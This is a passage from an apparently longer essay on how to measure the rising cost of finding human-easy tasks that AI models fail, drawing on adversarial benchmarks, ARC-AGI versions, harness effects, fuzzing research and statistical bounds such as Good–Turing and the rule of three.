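Nie and colleagues raised writers' pay from round to round. They note that the error rate measures a model's quality only if the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the texts stay constant. Better pay, like practice, can hide some of a model's improvement if the unit is attempts. If the unit is dollars, higher pay also tends to make the improvement look larger, because the same number of attempts costs more.

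Results also depend on who takes part. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, the success rate against the unchanged model still varied slightly from round to round, because the workers changed and some were better at fooling it. This variation looks like noise over 20 rounds, but someone who saw only two or three could easily mistake it for a trend.

Machine help reduces the measured time per failure much more. The best writing assistant tested by Bartolo and colleagues cut it about sevenfold, a larger change than any increase in the table. Workers asked the assistant for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so someone searching for failures might not think the help worth mentioning.

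Anyone writing questions in 2026 can use a chatbot far more capable than that assistant, and Li and colleagues drafted theirs with Claude. Comparing the unaided crowdworkers of 2019 with today's question writers would therefore understate, perhaps severely, how much harder models have become to fool.

### A falling solve rate

Failures also look cheaper to find when the standard for "easy for humans" is looser, and ARC-AGI shows that tasks can become harder for people even when the written rule is not relaxed. The rule became stricter with ARC-AGI-3, which required two people to complete a whole game rather than part of a puzzle, but the share of successful attempts fell from 62% on ARC-AGI-2 to 42% on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

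The real drop may be larger. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, while *ARC-AGI-3* counts only sessions with more than 30 actions. People who looked briefly at a puzzle and skipped it therefore lowered the solve rate, but *ARC-AGI-3* leaves out people who quickly gave up on a game.

Human scores on different tests can mean quite different things. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for visual tasks, compares models with people on three of them:

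- On ARC-AGI-3, the official baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so those who got stuck don't count.
- On AI GameStore, a set of video games, it is the median score of everyone who played, with two minutes per game.
- On two kinds of BabyVision puzzle, it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with college degrees, or 92.3%.

To match people on all three, a model would have to match the successful players on the first, a typical player in a hurry on the second, and a group of graduates on the third.

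### Correcting for the solve rate

Suppose that between two years the cost per accepted task doubles from $100 to $200, while the share of people who solve a typical task falls from 60% to 42%. The percentages are close to those for ARC-AGI, but the dollar amounts are invented. We can use the same standard for what counts as easy in both years by applying the rule from *Humanity's First Exam* and counting only tasks that at least three of four testers solve.

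The number of tasks that pass depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. At one extreme, everyone solves some tasks and no one solves the others, so an average solve rate of 60% means that 60 tasks in 100 pass, and 42% means that 42 do.

At the other extreme, all the tasks in a given year are equally hard, so each tester has the same chance *p* of solving any of them. The chance that at least three of four testers succeed is:

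4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

This comes to 47.5% when *p* is 0.60 and 20.3% when *p* is 0.42.

| | First year | Second year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted task | $100 | $200 | 2.0 times |
| Cost per passing task, if people solve all or none | $167 | $476 | 2.9 times |
| Cost per passing task, if all are equally hard | $210 | $985 | 4.7 times |

Real tests probably fall between these extremes. If the spread of difficulty is similar in both years, a cost that seems to have doubled has risen about three- to fivefold.

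Applying the milder correction to the actual ARC-AGI figures would change the rise in testers' pay per task from 2.4-fold to about 3.5-fold. This is a rough guide at best, because the 42% comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and because completing six or more levels takes more work than filling in one grid.

### Failures that belong to the harness

Harness problems usually exaggerate the trend. If poor software makes a model fail, failures seem very cheap to find in the first year. Once somebody fixes the software, failures seem expensive to find, even though the model hasn't improved.

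ARC-AGI-3 provides another example besides OpenAI's settings. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% in August. This doesn't prove that the harness caused all the original failures, because a large agent system may do some of the problem-solving itself.

*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the large grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored 0.4% on the official test in March. The rewritten games weren't exact copies, since some of the original logic is spatial, and public games are easier than private ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty came from reading and remembering grids rather than working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

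### Training on published failures

Once a test is public, companies can train on it, and the cost of finding more failures of the same kind rises. If the model has learned little else, this increase overstates how much harder it has become to find tasks that are easy for humans and that the model fails.

Nie and colleagues' results show how narrow the learning can be. Their first-round test set contained only examples that BERT had got wrong. After training on other first-round examples, BERT scored 44.2% on that test set, but its score on third-round examples rose only from 28.8% to 29.3%. Someone who retested it only on first-round examples would have seen a large improvement.

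One model's published failures can also make a different model harder to fool. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a much weaker model. On questions that RoBERTa couldn't answer after ordinary training, it then scored 39.9 on a 100-point scale of word overlap. Training it instead on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself gave almost the same score, 41.0.

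To check how far the learning has spread, researchers can give searchers a new format and see whether the cost stays high.

### Missing drafts

Most benchmark builders, including the *HumanSightBench* team, don't report how many draft questions they discarded, so readers can't tell whether usable questions are getting harder to find. Suppose a team discards half its drafts one year and nine-tenths of them three years later, because models now solve most of what it writes. To publish 100 questions, it needs 200 drafts the first time and 1,000 the second. Models might score the same on both tests, even though the second took five times as many drafts.

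More examples are lost in checking. In the 20-round experiment, checkers rejected about 30% of the examples when writers had no model to fool, 35% when they faced the fixed model and 37% when they faced the retrained one. Those differences are small, and the researchers recorded them. Nobody has counted the drafts that writers abandon after testing them privately on a chatbot, which are probably a much bigger gap in the record.

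### Sentences, puzzles and games

A sentence takes a minute to write and a game can take weeks to build, so a rise in cost from one to the other is weak evidence about models. Chollet and colleagues call ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019, which means the unit of cost changed at the same time as the models.

Percentages are also hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues warned that error rates on Dynabench's four tasks weren't necessarily comparable, because the interfaces and models differed.

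Hours are a better measure, but only if everyone counts them the same way. Romero Diaz and colleagues had annotators work alone, in pairs and in threes. The elapsed time per success was between 23 and 26 minutes in every arrangement, so adding people barely sped up the work. But the total paid time per success rose from 26 minutes for one person to 46 for a pair and 74 for a group of three.

Practice, machine help, a falling solve rate and missing drafts make the rise in cost look smaller than it is, while harness failures and training on published tests make it look larger. For text, the understatement is probably larger than the exaggeration because the assistant had a large effect, but for games, harness failures could easily matter more.

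### A protocol for a proper series

A group that wanted to measure discovery cost every year could do the following:

1. Hire a fixed pool of searchers with a fixed budget of hours, and hold their pay constant after inflation. Each year, randomly assign them to the newest model or to an old one, and run both groups at the same time.
2. Keep the old model as a control. It should be an open model, and its harness should stay the same too. The new model should run with its maker's recommended settings.
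3. Show every candidate failure to ten new people who don't know how the model answered, and accept it only if eight of them solve it.
4. Use several formats, such as short questions, pictures and small grid puzzles, and give searchers some time to try anything they like. Report each format separately.
5. Log every attempt, including abandoned drafts, minutes spent and any software that suggested ideas.
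6. Report hours per verified failure with an uncertainty range.

Ten testers are worth the extra cost. A task that only 60% of people can solve would pass the three-in-four rule with four testers 48% of the time, but it would pass the ten-tester rule only 17% of the time. A task that 90% of people can solve would pass the ten-tester rule 93% of the time.

The control makes it possible to calculate a relative cost:

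relative cost = hours per failure for the new model ÷ hours per failure for the old model

Suppose that in the first year, finding a failure takes 3 hours with the new model and 2 with the old one, for a relative cost of 1.5. Two years later, searchers are more skilled and have better software. Finding a failure still takes 3 hours with that year's new model, but only 1 hour with the old one. The raw cost has not changed, but the relative cost has doubled to 3. The method assumes that practice and software help equally against both models, which may not be true if searchers learn the old model's quirks.

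The minutes spent on each task are hard to log when people work on several tasks at once. Developers at the ARC-AGI-3 studio worked fastest with three or four games in progress, so a weekly timesheet wouldn't show how long each game took. The log should also keep the individual times, because a few failures that took very long to find can distort the average. Between the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, the mean time to find a failure rose by 78%, but the median rose by 51%.

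### How many failures it would take

If failures turn up independently, dividing and multiplying the estimated hours per failure by e^(1.96/√*n*), where *n* is the number of failures found, gives a rough 95% range. Romero Diaz and colleagues' solo annotator averaged 25.6 minutes over 21 successes, so the range is about 17 to 39 minutes. Comparing two yearly results based on 21 failures each wouldn't reliably distinguish a 50% increase from no change. Detecting an increase of about a third would take 100 failures in each year.

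The true range would be wider, because one talented searcher may find a weakness and use it to produce twenty failures. Resampling whole searchers instead of individual failures would account for this.

With a fixed number of search hours, the estimate of the average time needed to find a failure also becomes less precise as failures become rarer. If each failure takes an average of 2 hours to find, 200 hours of searching would produce about 100. At 20 hours each, it would produce about 10, and the true average could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate. If 200 hours of searching produced no failures, the average would probably be above 67 hours per failure.

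Quick formats seem affordable. Finding 100 failures for each of two models in three formats, at 2 hours per failure, would take 1,200 hours, or $30,000 at $25 an hour. That is about half of what the ARC Prize Foundation paid in base fees to test its games on people, but it excludes the cost of the checkers and the models. New games would cost far more, so a yearly series probably couldn't include them.

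### Who has tried something similar

Dynabench had much of this design in 2021, including live models, human checking and repeated rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a system for adding new tasks to the platform, which could have supplied the variety of formats. But the platform was meant to have annotators test the latest models, and the plans didn't include a permanent control model or a fixed pool of searchers.

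The 20-round experiment had the control and a strict checking rule. Three checkers had to agree on an example's label, or four out of five if the first three disagreed. But each round took only about a day, so the experiment lasted only weeks and used models from one period.

Red-teaming is another partial precedent. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 people attacked three versions of one model, and 1.5% of their attempts succeeded against the original, compared with 0.2% against the best-protected version.

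Another idea, from the Epoch AI discussion, is to track spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. That would show whether testing is keeping up with the industry, but not whether failures cost more to find, because spending could also rise if companies wanted more tests.

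## What rising, flat or falling costs would reveal

Even a well-measured series of discovery costs could be interpreted in more than one way. A rising cost could mean that AI's abilities are becoming more even, or only that models have learned one kind of puzzle. A simple model of how searching depletes the failures left to find helps distinguish these explanations.

### A model of depletion

Suppose an AI system has several kinds of failure, and a searcher comes across each kind at a steady rate. A kind stays open until the developer fixes it. Then:

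expected hours to the next failure = 1 ÷ (sum of the rates of the kinds still open)

For example, a searcher might catch the system miscounting objects once an hour, misreading a clock once every 10 hours, and getting confused by mirrors once every 100 hours. These are rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per hour.

| Kinds still open | Total rate per hour | Expected hours to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
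| Counting, clocks and mirrors | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Clocks and mirrors | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| Mirrors | 0.01 | 100 |
| Mirrors and a new format | 0.51 | 2.0 |

A steep rise in the cost of finding failures doesn't mean that few kinds of failure remain. Searchers usually find the common kinds first, so developers tend to fix those first, and the cost rises. Fixing two of the original three kinds raises the cost about 110-fold, even though the third remains.

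In the last row, somebody thinks of a new format that yields 0.5 failures per hour. The time needed to find one failure drops from 100 hours to about 2, although the system hasn't become worse. It would have failed at the new format all along, but nobody had tried it.

The formula leaves out the time spent inventing the format. If that took 300 hours and the format produced 100 failures before the developer fixed it, inventing the format would add 3 hours per failure, which is more than the search takes.

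### What each view predicts

People who expect AI's unevenness to pass think progress is fairly general, so training that helps a model with grid puzzles should also help it with games and picture tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Those who expect the unevenness to last think progress is more local, so a model can master one format and still do very badly at the next.

On both views, the cost rises within a format as models learn it. The views differ on the cost of finding failures when a format is new. Suppose test builders introduce one new format a year, and ignore any failures left over from older ones:

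| | Starting rates per hour | Starting costs in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness is passing | 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 | 2, 20, 200 |
| Unevenness is lasting | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2, 2 |

How quickly models learn each format is a separate matter. If models failed every new format at first but mastered it within a month, AI would remain uneven even though no particular gap lasted long. So a format's short useful life is weaker evidence that the unevenness is temporary than it may seem.

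### Starting costs in ARC-AGI

At first glance, the ARC-AGI versions fit the lasting view. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 podcast interview *Francois Chollet*, Chollet recalled that GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles in 2020. The best program in that year's competition solved about 20% of the private ones. The o3 preview started at about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best frontier model at 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models did no better at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%.

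So the best AI of the time failed almost every task in a new version, and the number of finished tasks needed to find one it failed stayed close to 1. The reset on ARC-AGI-2 is especially hard to explain on the passing view, because the format hadn't changed. The o3 preview had scored between 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI-1, and that skill barely carried over to grid puzzles that combined more ideas.

However, the Foundation picks formats that models are bad at. While the games were in development, Kamradt told Scientific American that no AI had beaten even one level in internal testing. The studio didn't choose individual games because models failed them, but it went ahead with games as a format knowing that models did badly at them. Models will score low at first on a format chosen this way, whichever view is right. To tell the views apart, we would need to know how many formats the builders rejected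 because models could already handle them, and they haven't published a list.

The tasks also took people longer. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle took at least five times as long as an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 testing took 427.9 hours over 2,893 attempts, or about 9 minutes per game, including games people gave up on. If quick tasks that models fail had become scarce, builders would have had to move to longer ones, and the starting scores don't capture that extra effort. But the Foundation also wanted to test exploration and planning, which was a separate reason to choose longer tasks.

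How quickly models learned the games is better evidence for the passing view. Within six months of the launch, GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered the hidden games with the provider adapter. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks that the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as setting goals, planning and exploring, also underlie AI's recent mathematical proofs. If so, progress should carry over to untried formats.

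A high score by frontier models on ARC-AGI-4 at launch would support the view that the gap between them and humans is temporary. A low score would support the view that it is lasting, but only if most people can do the tasks.

### Starting costs in pictures

Picture tests have followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. As models improved, failures became harder to find on the same questions, but new tests made them easier to find again. At release, the two newest tests took 2.2 and 2.9 finished questions per failure, fewer than the 4.5 for BlindTest in 2024.

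Most of these comparisons have the same selection problem as ARC-AGI, but two tests from 2026, BabyVision and *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, largely avoid it at the level of individual questions. Their papers don't describe choosing questions because models failed them. In January, the best model scored 49.7% on BabyVision, compared with 94.1% for people. In October, the best model scored 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, compared with 93.1% for people. Models improved a great deal between January and October, yet the best one still failed about half of a new set of picture questions.

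This is probably the best evidence in the records that starting costs haven't risen. But it comes from only two tests, done nine months apart on different skills, and both teams chose subjects where they suspected models were weak.

A cleaner test would choose the formats without first checking how models do on them. Each year, researchers could draw 20 kinds of puzzle at random from children's activity books and count the kinds on which the best model does worse than people. If the count fell from 12 to 3 over a few years, that would be good evidence that the unevenness is temporary. If it stayed near 12 even though models went on to master each year's puzzles, the unevenness would be lasting, at least for that sort of task.

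### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers have long faced a similar question about bugs. They often search for them with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software and checks for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the computing power needed for new finds grows. They used more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs.

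They found that adding machines makes it much faster to find known bugs again. By their calculation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to rediscover a set of vulnerabilities that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional new bug required multiplying the number of machines, for instance by two.

Their explanation is close to the depletion model. If each try has a probability *p* of hitting a particular kind of bug, the expected number of kinds found after *n* tries is the sum, over all kinds, of:

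1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three kinds of failure have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 of being found on each try, the expected number of kinds found is about 0.8 after 10 tries, 1.7 after 100 and 2.6 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in tries adds roughly one more kind.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds new bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After Google fixes those, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five others. If AI failures on easy tasks behave like this, we should expect the cost of any search that sticks to one method to rise steeply, whether or not AI's abilities are becoming more even.

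The pattern can also break. On libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the fuzzer suddenly began reaching new parts of the code faster. The researchers let it run for three months and found two phases, each with its own steady trend. Extrapolating from the early results would have underestimated how much was left to find.

A fuzzer can't devise a new way to search, so Böhme and Falk's results apply to someone who keeps using the same tool, but people switch tools. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each new tool exposes bugs that earlier ones couldn't reach, and that this is why automated testing has kept finding bugs in the same software for a decade. Its publisher, the security company AISLE, has a commercial interest in this view, but the view matches what happened when test builders moved from grids to games.

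The supply of simple tasks that AI models fail may never run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses whether vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, roughly meaning there is always another one nearby. If simple AI failures were dense, the cost of finding them could keep rising for decades without anyone finding the last one.

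### Estimating what nobody has found

Searchers can estimate how much they have missed from how often they find the same thing twice. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists, who use it to judge how many species a survey has overlooked. It goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code and is known as the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next try finds a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total tries

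Suppose someone writes 300 questions and a model fails 40 of them. The failures fall into 12 kinds, and 6 of them came up only once. The chance that the next question exposes a new kind of failure is about 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, so finding one should take about 50 more questions. At 10 minutes per question, that's a little over 8 hours.

Finding another failure of any kind would take only 7.5 questions, or 75 minutes. A group that reported only that time would miss how hard it had become to learn anything new about the model.

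The searcher nearly missed each kind that came up only once, so if there were many such kinds, the searcher probably missed many others entirely. If every kind had come up five times, that searcher would probably have little left to find.

Follow-up attempts can easily distort the estimate. A person who finds a new weakness will naturally try it again, and then it no longer counts as a kind seen once. If the person follows up every find, the estimate falls to zero no matter how many weaknesses remain. Böhme's method assumes that the search doesn't change much in response to what it finds. It worked reasonably well for a fuzzer that violates this assumption, but people probably violate it more.

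### When a search finds nothing

If the model passes all 300 questions, there are no failures to sort into kinds. Böhme instead sorts every try, including the ones the model passes. Suppose the 300 questions cover many topics, 9 of which came up only once. The chance that the next question is on a new topic is then about 9 in 300, or 3%. Any failure must belong to a category the search hasn't reached, so the chance of a failure should also be at most about 3%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the same bound for programs in which testers have found no errors.

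The bound is only as reliable as the categories, though. If all 300 questions went into one broad category called "counting", no category would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. But a model that miscounts one picture in 200 would have a 22% chance of passing all 300.

A cruder method, the rule of three, works without categories. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tries is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 1%. More generally, after *n* independent tries without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

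Even with a limit of 1%, the model could give 10,000 wrong answers if a million people each asked it one question of this sort. At 10 minutes per question, the 300 tries would take 50 hours, and the result would still allow for an average of one failure every 17 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 tries.

The tries also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the car wash question might be worth only a few separate tries.

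Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of questions the searcher tends to write. Böhme compares this to catching animals, where a net misses anything smaller than its mesh and a light trap misses insects that light doesn't attract.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed more than half of the trick questions that Wu and colleagues found with software. Someone who had tested it only on Li and colleagues' car-wash-type questions would have concluded that it had no trouble with hidden requirements.

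The kind of task matters at least as much as who is searching for it. GPT-5.5 answered 84.5% of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly but scored 0.43% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Even a perfect score on the exam would not have predicted that result.

### Other reasons for a rising cost

Costs may rise because searchers run out of ideas. This would show up as a rise in the cost of fooling the protocol's old model too. In the 20-round experiment, writers kept fooling the fixed model at about the same rate, so searchers don't inevitably run out of ideas, at least over a few weeks. But those writers could repeat tricks that worked, and new ideas may run out sooner.

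Models may also come to fail on long tasks, which searchers rarely try because of their length. Having ten people check a 90-second question takes 15 minutes of paid time in total. Having them check a two-hour task, such as planning a day trip with a group of friends who keep changing their minds, would take 20 hours, or 80 times as much. Each verified failure would be expensive even if models failed every long task.

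Physical tasks are harder still to include. Most people can fold a towel or find the milk in an unfamiliar supermarket, but testing an AI on these requires a robot, and a failure may come from the robot's grip rather than the AI. None of the records in the earlier sections covers physical tasks. A series based on text, pictures and games could show failures becoming very rare while AI remained far behind people at physical tasks.

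Developers may also have focused on one format. When Poetiq's harness did well on ARC-AGI-2, The Decoder reported one observer's objection that the approach might not transfer to real uses. Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialized but the system behind it was general. Testing the same system on an unrelated format would help settle such arguments, because if the improvement was narrow, the cost of finding tasks in that format shouldn't change.

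### Other reasons for a flat or falling cost

Better tools can keep the measured cost flat even as models become harder to fool. In Bartolo and colleagues' experiment, the best writing assistant made searchers seven times faster, which would offset a model becoming seven times harder to fool. Loosening the standard for what counts as easy for humans has a similar effect, since it lets in tasks that more people fail.

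Costs can stay flat because nobody has tried to fix the failures. Under the depletion model, developers remove a weakness once people find it, but they may have little reason to teach an AI model to count tangled loops. Searchers could then exploit the same weakness for years. Flat costs would show that the gap persists, but not that it would survive a serious attempt to close it.

The cost can even fall because models have become more capable. In 2019, BERT had no way to attempt reading a clock face or playing a game. Once models could accept pictures and use software, there were many more easy tasks they could attempt and fail. In the depletion model, each new ability adds rates to the total. A series that includes new formats could therefore show the cost of finding failures falling even while models improved at everything they could already do.

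### Kamradt's definition and its critics

Kamradt said that AGI has arrived when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. But failing to find such problems doesn't show that there are none. The same limit applies to software testing. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that even if a fuzzer runs for a year without finding a vulnerability, its owner can't claim with any confidence that none exists.

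One reply is that Kamradt's wording is about whether people can find tasks that are easy for humans and that AI fails, not whether any exist. An unsuccessful search is therefore the right sort of evidence, and a bound like the rule of three shows how strong it is.

This reply makes AGI depend partly on the people searching. If a hundred people look for a month and find nothing, the AI seems to qualify under this definition. If somebody then invents a better way to search and finds a failure in an afternoon, the same AI no longer qualifies, although it hasn't changed. Kamradt reduces this problem by including anything that "humanity in general" can find, but nobody can observe when humanity has run out of ideas. In practice, the definition can rule out AGI but never quite confirm it.

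Even a successful search can mislead, because the harness may have caused the model's failure. A fuzzer that crashes a program, by contrast, has certainly found a bug. OpenAI notes that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two changed settings. Anyone applying Kamradt's definition in July 2026 would have had to decide which result counted.

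A more serious problem is that individual people would fail the test too. In their 2024 conversation, Patel pointed out to Chollet that humans have general intelligence but vary widely on puzzles like these. Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, while the Foundation's paper on the benchmark gives 60%. Someone could easily come up with puzzles that some people can solve and a particular test-taker can't, but nobody would conclude that the test-taker lacks general intelligence.

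The definition could be adjusted to allow for this. Researchers could run the same search against a person, looking for tasks that eight in ten people solve but this person gets wrong, and measure how long each one takes to find. An AI would then meet the standard in a given format once its failures were as hard to find as a typical person's, rather than when nobody could find any. On Li and colleagues' everyday questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro already roughly met this standard, with 12 failed pairs compared with about 13 for a typical rater. On the newest picture tests, even GPT-6 Astra fell far short of it.

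This version sets a standard that an AI can meet, and it requires only a limited search. But it loses some of the appeal of Kamradt's version, which anyone can apply by typing a question into a chatbot.

### Chollet's view

Chollet thinks of intelligence as the ability to handle things one hasn't prepared for. He told Patel that people confuse it with skill. A model can become skilled at millions of tasks by training on them, but the number of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so its training will always leave out almost all of them.

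In the depletion model, this means developers can't eliminate the failures by fixing one kind after another. They would have to build a system that learns unfamiliar tasks as it encounters them, which would lower the rates in every format at once. Chollet's argument therefore supports the lasting view for models that mostly recall what they have learned, and the passing view for models that can adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

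Patel suspected that ARC scores would rise slowly and then jump toward 100%, as they had on other benchmarks. Chollet called this an empirical question. He was skeptical that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but the o3 preview scored 88% that December. Mike Knoop, who runs the prize with him, also expected ARC to take years, and quoted a statistician's saying, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes." His guess was reasonable for a test that had already lasted more than four years, but it proved wrong within months.

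Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to something truly new to it. Recent results come close to that. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, and the system learned about each one only from its conversation history and its own files. It still scored 75.56%. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

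ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format. Skeptics could add that after six months of attention, games of this type may no longer have been new to the companies training the models.

### Whether new versions move the goalposts

People often complain that whenever AI beats a test meant to show an ability it lacked, the test's builders replace the test instead of conceding that AI now has that ability.

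The timing mostly counts against this. Chollet was already planning a second version in 2024, before any AI had come close to beating the first, because he thought some of the puzzles were redundant or too similar to things online. He also told Patel that solving ARC wouldn't necessarily be AGI. The Foundation gave a similar warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3, so it lowered expectations before the models succeeded.

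The complaint is still partly valid. If no score on any version can establish AGI, the tests can only provide evidence against it. Each launch also produces a headline that humans score 100% and AI almost nothing, and some of those gaps are weak evidence about intelligence. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were "a fleeting artifact" that would stop mattering once models had better memory or could better understand unfamiliar games. Within two months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without its developer's memory system and 99.9% with it, so both guesses were partly right.

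A new version should count as moving the goalposts only if a smaller share of ordinary people can solve its tasks. If the share is the same, the builders have only found another place where AI falls short of the same standard. By this measure, the goalposts moved somewhat between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, since people succeeded less often on ARC-AGI-3's games. They would move much further if ARC-AGI-4 required inventions that most people couldn't come up with.
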